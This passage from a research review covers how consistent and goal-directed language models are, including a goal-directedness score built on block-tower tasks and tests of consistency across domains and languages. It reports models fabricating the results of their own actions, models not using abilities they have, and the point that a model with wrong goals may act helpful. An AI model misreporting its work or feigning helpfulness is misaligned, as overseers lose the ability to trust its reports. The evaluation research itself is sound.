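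More recent models still show gaps of this kind. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers. On one kind of task, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging. At listing, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Opus only 0.08 lower. Both still had a large gap on computer code. More capable models still seem to have the problem, but on harder material.

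The size of such a gap depends a lot on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examined whether models use what they know about people's beliefs. For example, a model might recognise that a shopper can't know the milk in a carton is sour, yet predict that she will put it back. On one benchmark, models did 21 to 72 percentage points worse at applying such knowledge than at stating it. On another, the difference was at most 8.5 points.

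### Ability that a model does not use

An agent can fall short without contradicting itself, by not using abilities that it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this by testing a model's sub-skills separately, predicting how well it would do on a larger task if it used them fully, and comparing the prediction with its actual score:

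goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score).

In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is imprecise. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a separate test of measuring skill implies that a model could average 17 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain its skill allows, which is 1.2/2, or 0.6. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it does as well as its skill allows.

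This is close to the coherent fraction in Sohl-Dickstein's rule of thumb, but ability is measured separately. Most of the eight models tested did not use their abilities fully. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. The length of the text the models had to track did not explain the decline.

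Goal-directedness was not strongly related to capability. GPT-4o, for example, was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks when it had nothing else to do, but did no better than models that were worse at building when it also had to plan the arrangement. Models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait. Urging a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

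The score is accurate only if the sub-skill tests draw out a model's full ability. If a model underperforms on those tests too, the prediction is too low and the model's goal-directedness looks too high. The researchers used only block-building tasks, and they left out models that reason at length because those models often made up the results of their own actions.

The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short and finish promptly might measure each block only once because it is balancing two aims sensibly. An observer who knew only about the goal of building the tower would think the model half-hearted, much as the observer explanation predicts. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore examines models' internal representations as well as their behaviour. It argues that task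 success becomes weaker evidence of a system's goals as systems grow more capable, because a system with the wrong goals may have good reason to be helpful.

### Consistency from one domain to another

GPT-3.5 divided budgets almost flawlessly, but a version of it broke the negation rule badly on more than half of the questions in tests by Fluri and colleagues. A model can evidently be consistent in one domain but not another, so high scores within individual domains don't rule out the kind of disorder the capability explanation predicts.

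Several studies from 2026 look for contradictions by testing the same model in different settings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model ranks countries differently depending on the context in which a developer deploys it. The researchers then collected 122,500 choices per model and fitted a separate utility function for each of five contexts to test whether a model has one set of values or several. This test is more demanding than fitting one function to answers that all come from the same kind of prompt.

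Training for consistency in one area doesn't necessarily improve it in others either. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) studied ways of getting models to give the same answers in different languages. Two methods that worked well on the facts used in training made little difference on a test covering other subjects. Similarly, in the forecasting experiments, correcting one kind of conflict did not reliably correct others.

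Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested 26 models on six benchmarks in reasoning, factual knowledge and programming. They added material on the same topic that should not affect the answer, and measured how much the answer changed. Answers that changed less were more likely to be correct. Instability is therefore a useful warning sign when there is no answer key, although a stable answer can still be wrong.

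People are an imperfect standard here. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by one or two cultural values and found that the groups matched those based on all six values little better than chance. This was true both of people's survey answers and of answers from models imitating those countries. A person's opinions on one subject may have little to do with her opinions on another without contradicting them, and the same could be true of a model.

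To find a real conflict across domains, a tester needs two answers that bear on each other. For example, the tester could ask a model advising a patient how likely a drug's side effect is, and later ask it to price insurance against the same side effect. Most of the tests above repeat one question in a new setting or compare questions on one subject. The number of pairs of fields grows as quickly as the number of pairs of beliefs, and a researcher who tests each field separately will check none of these pairs.
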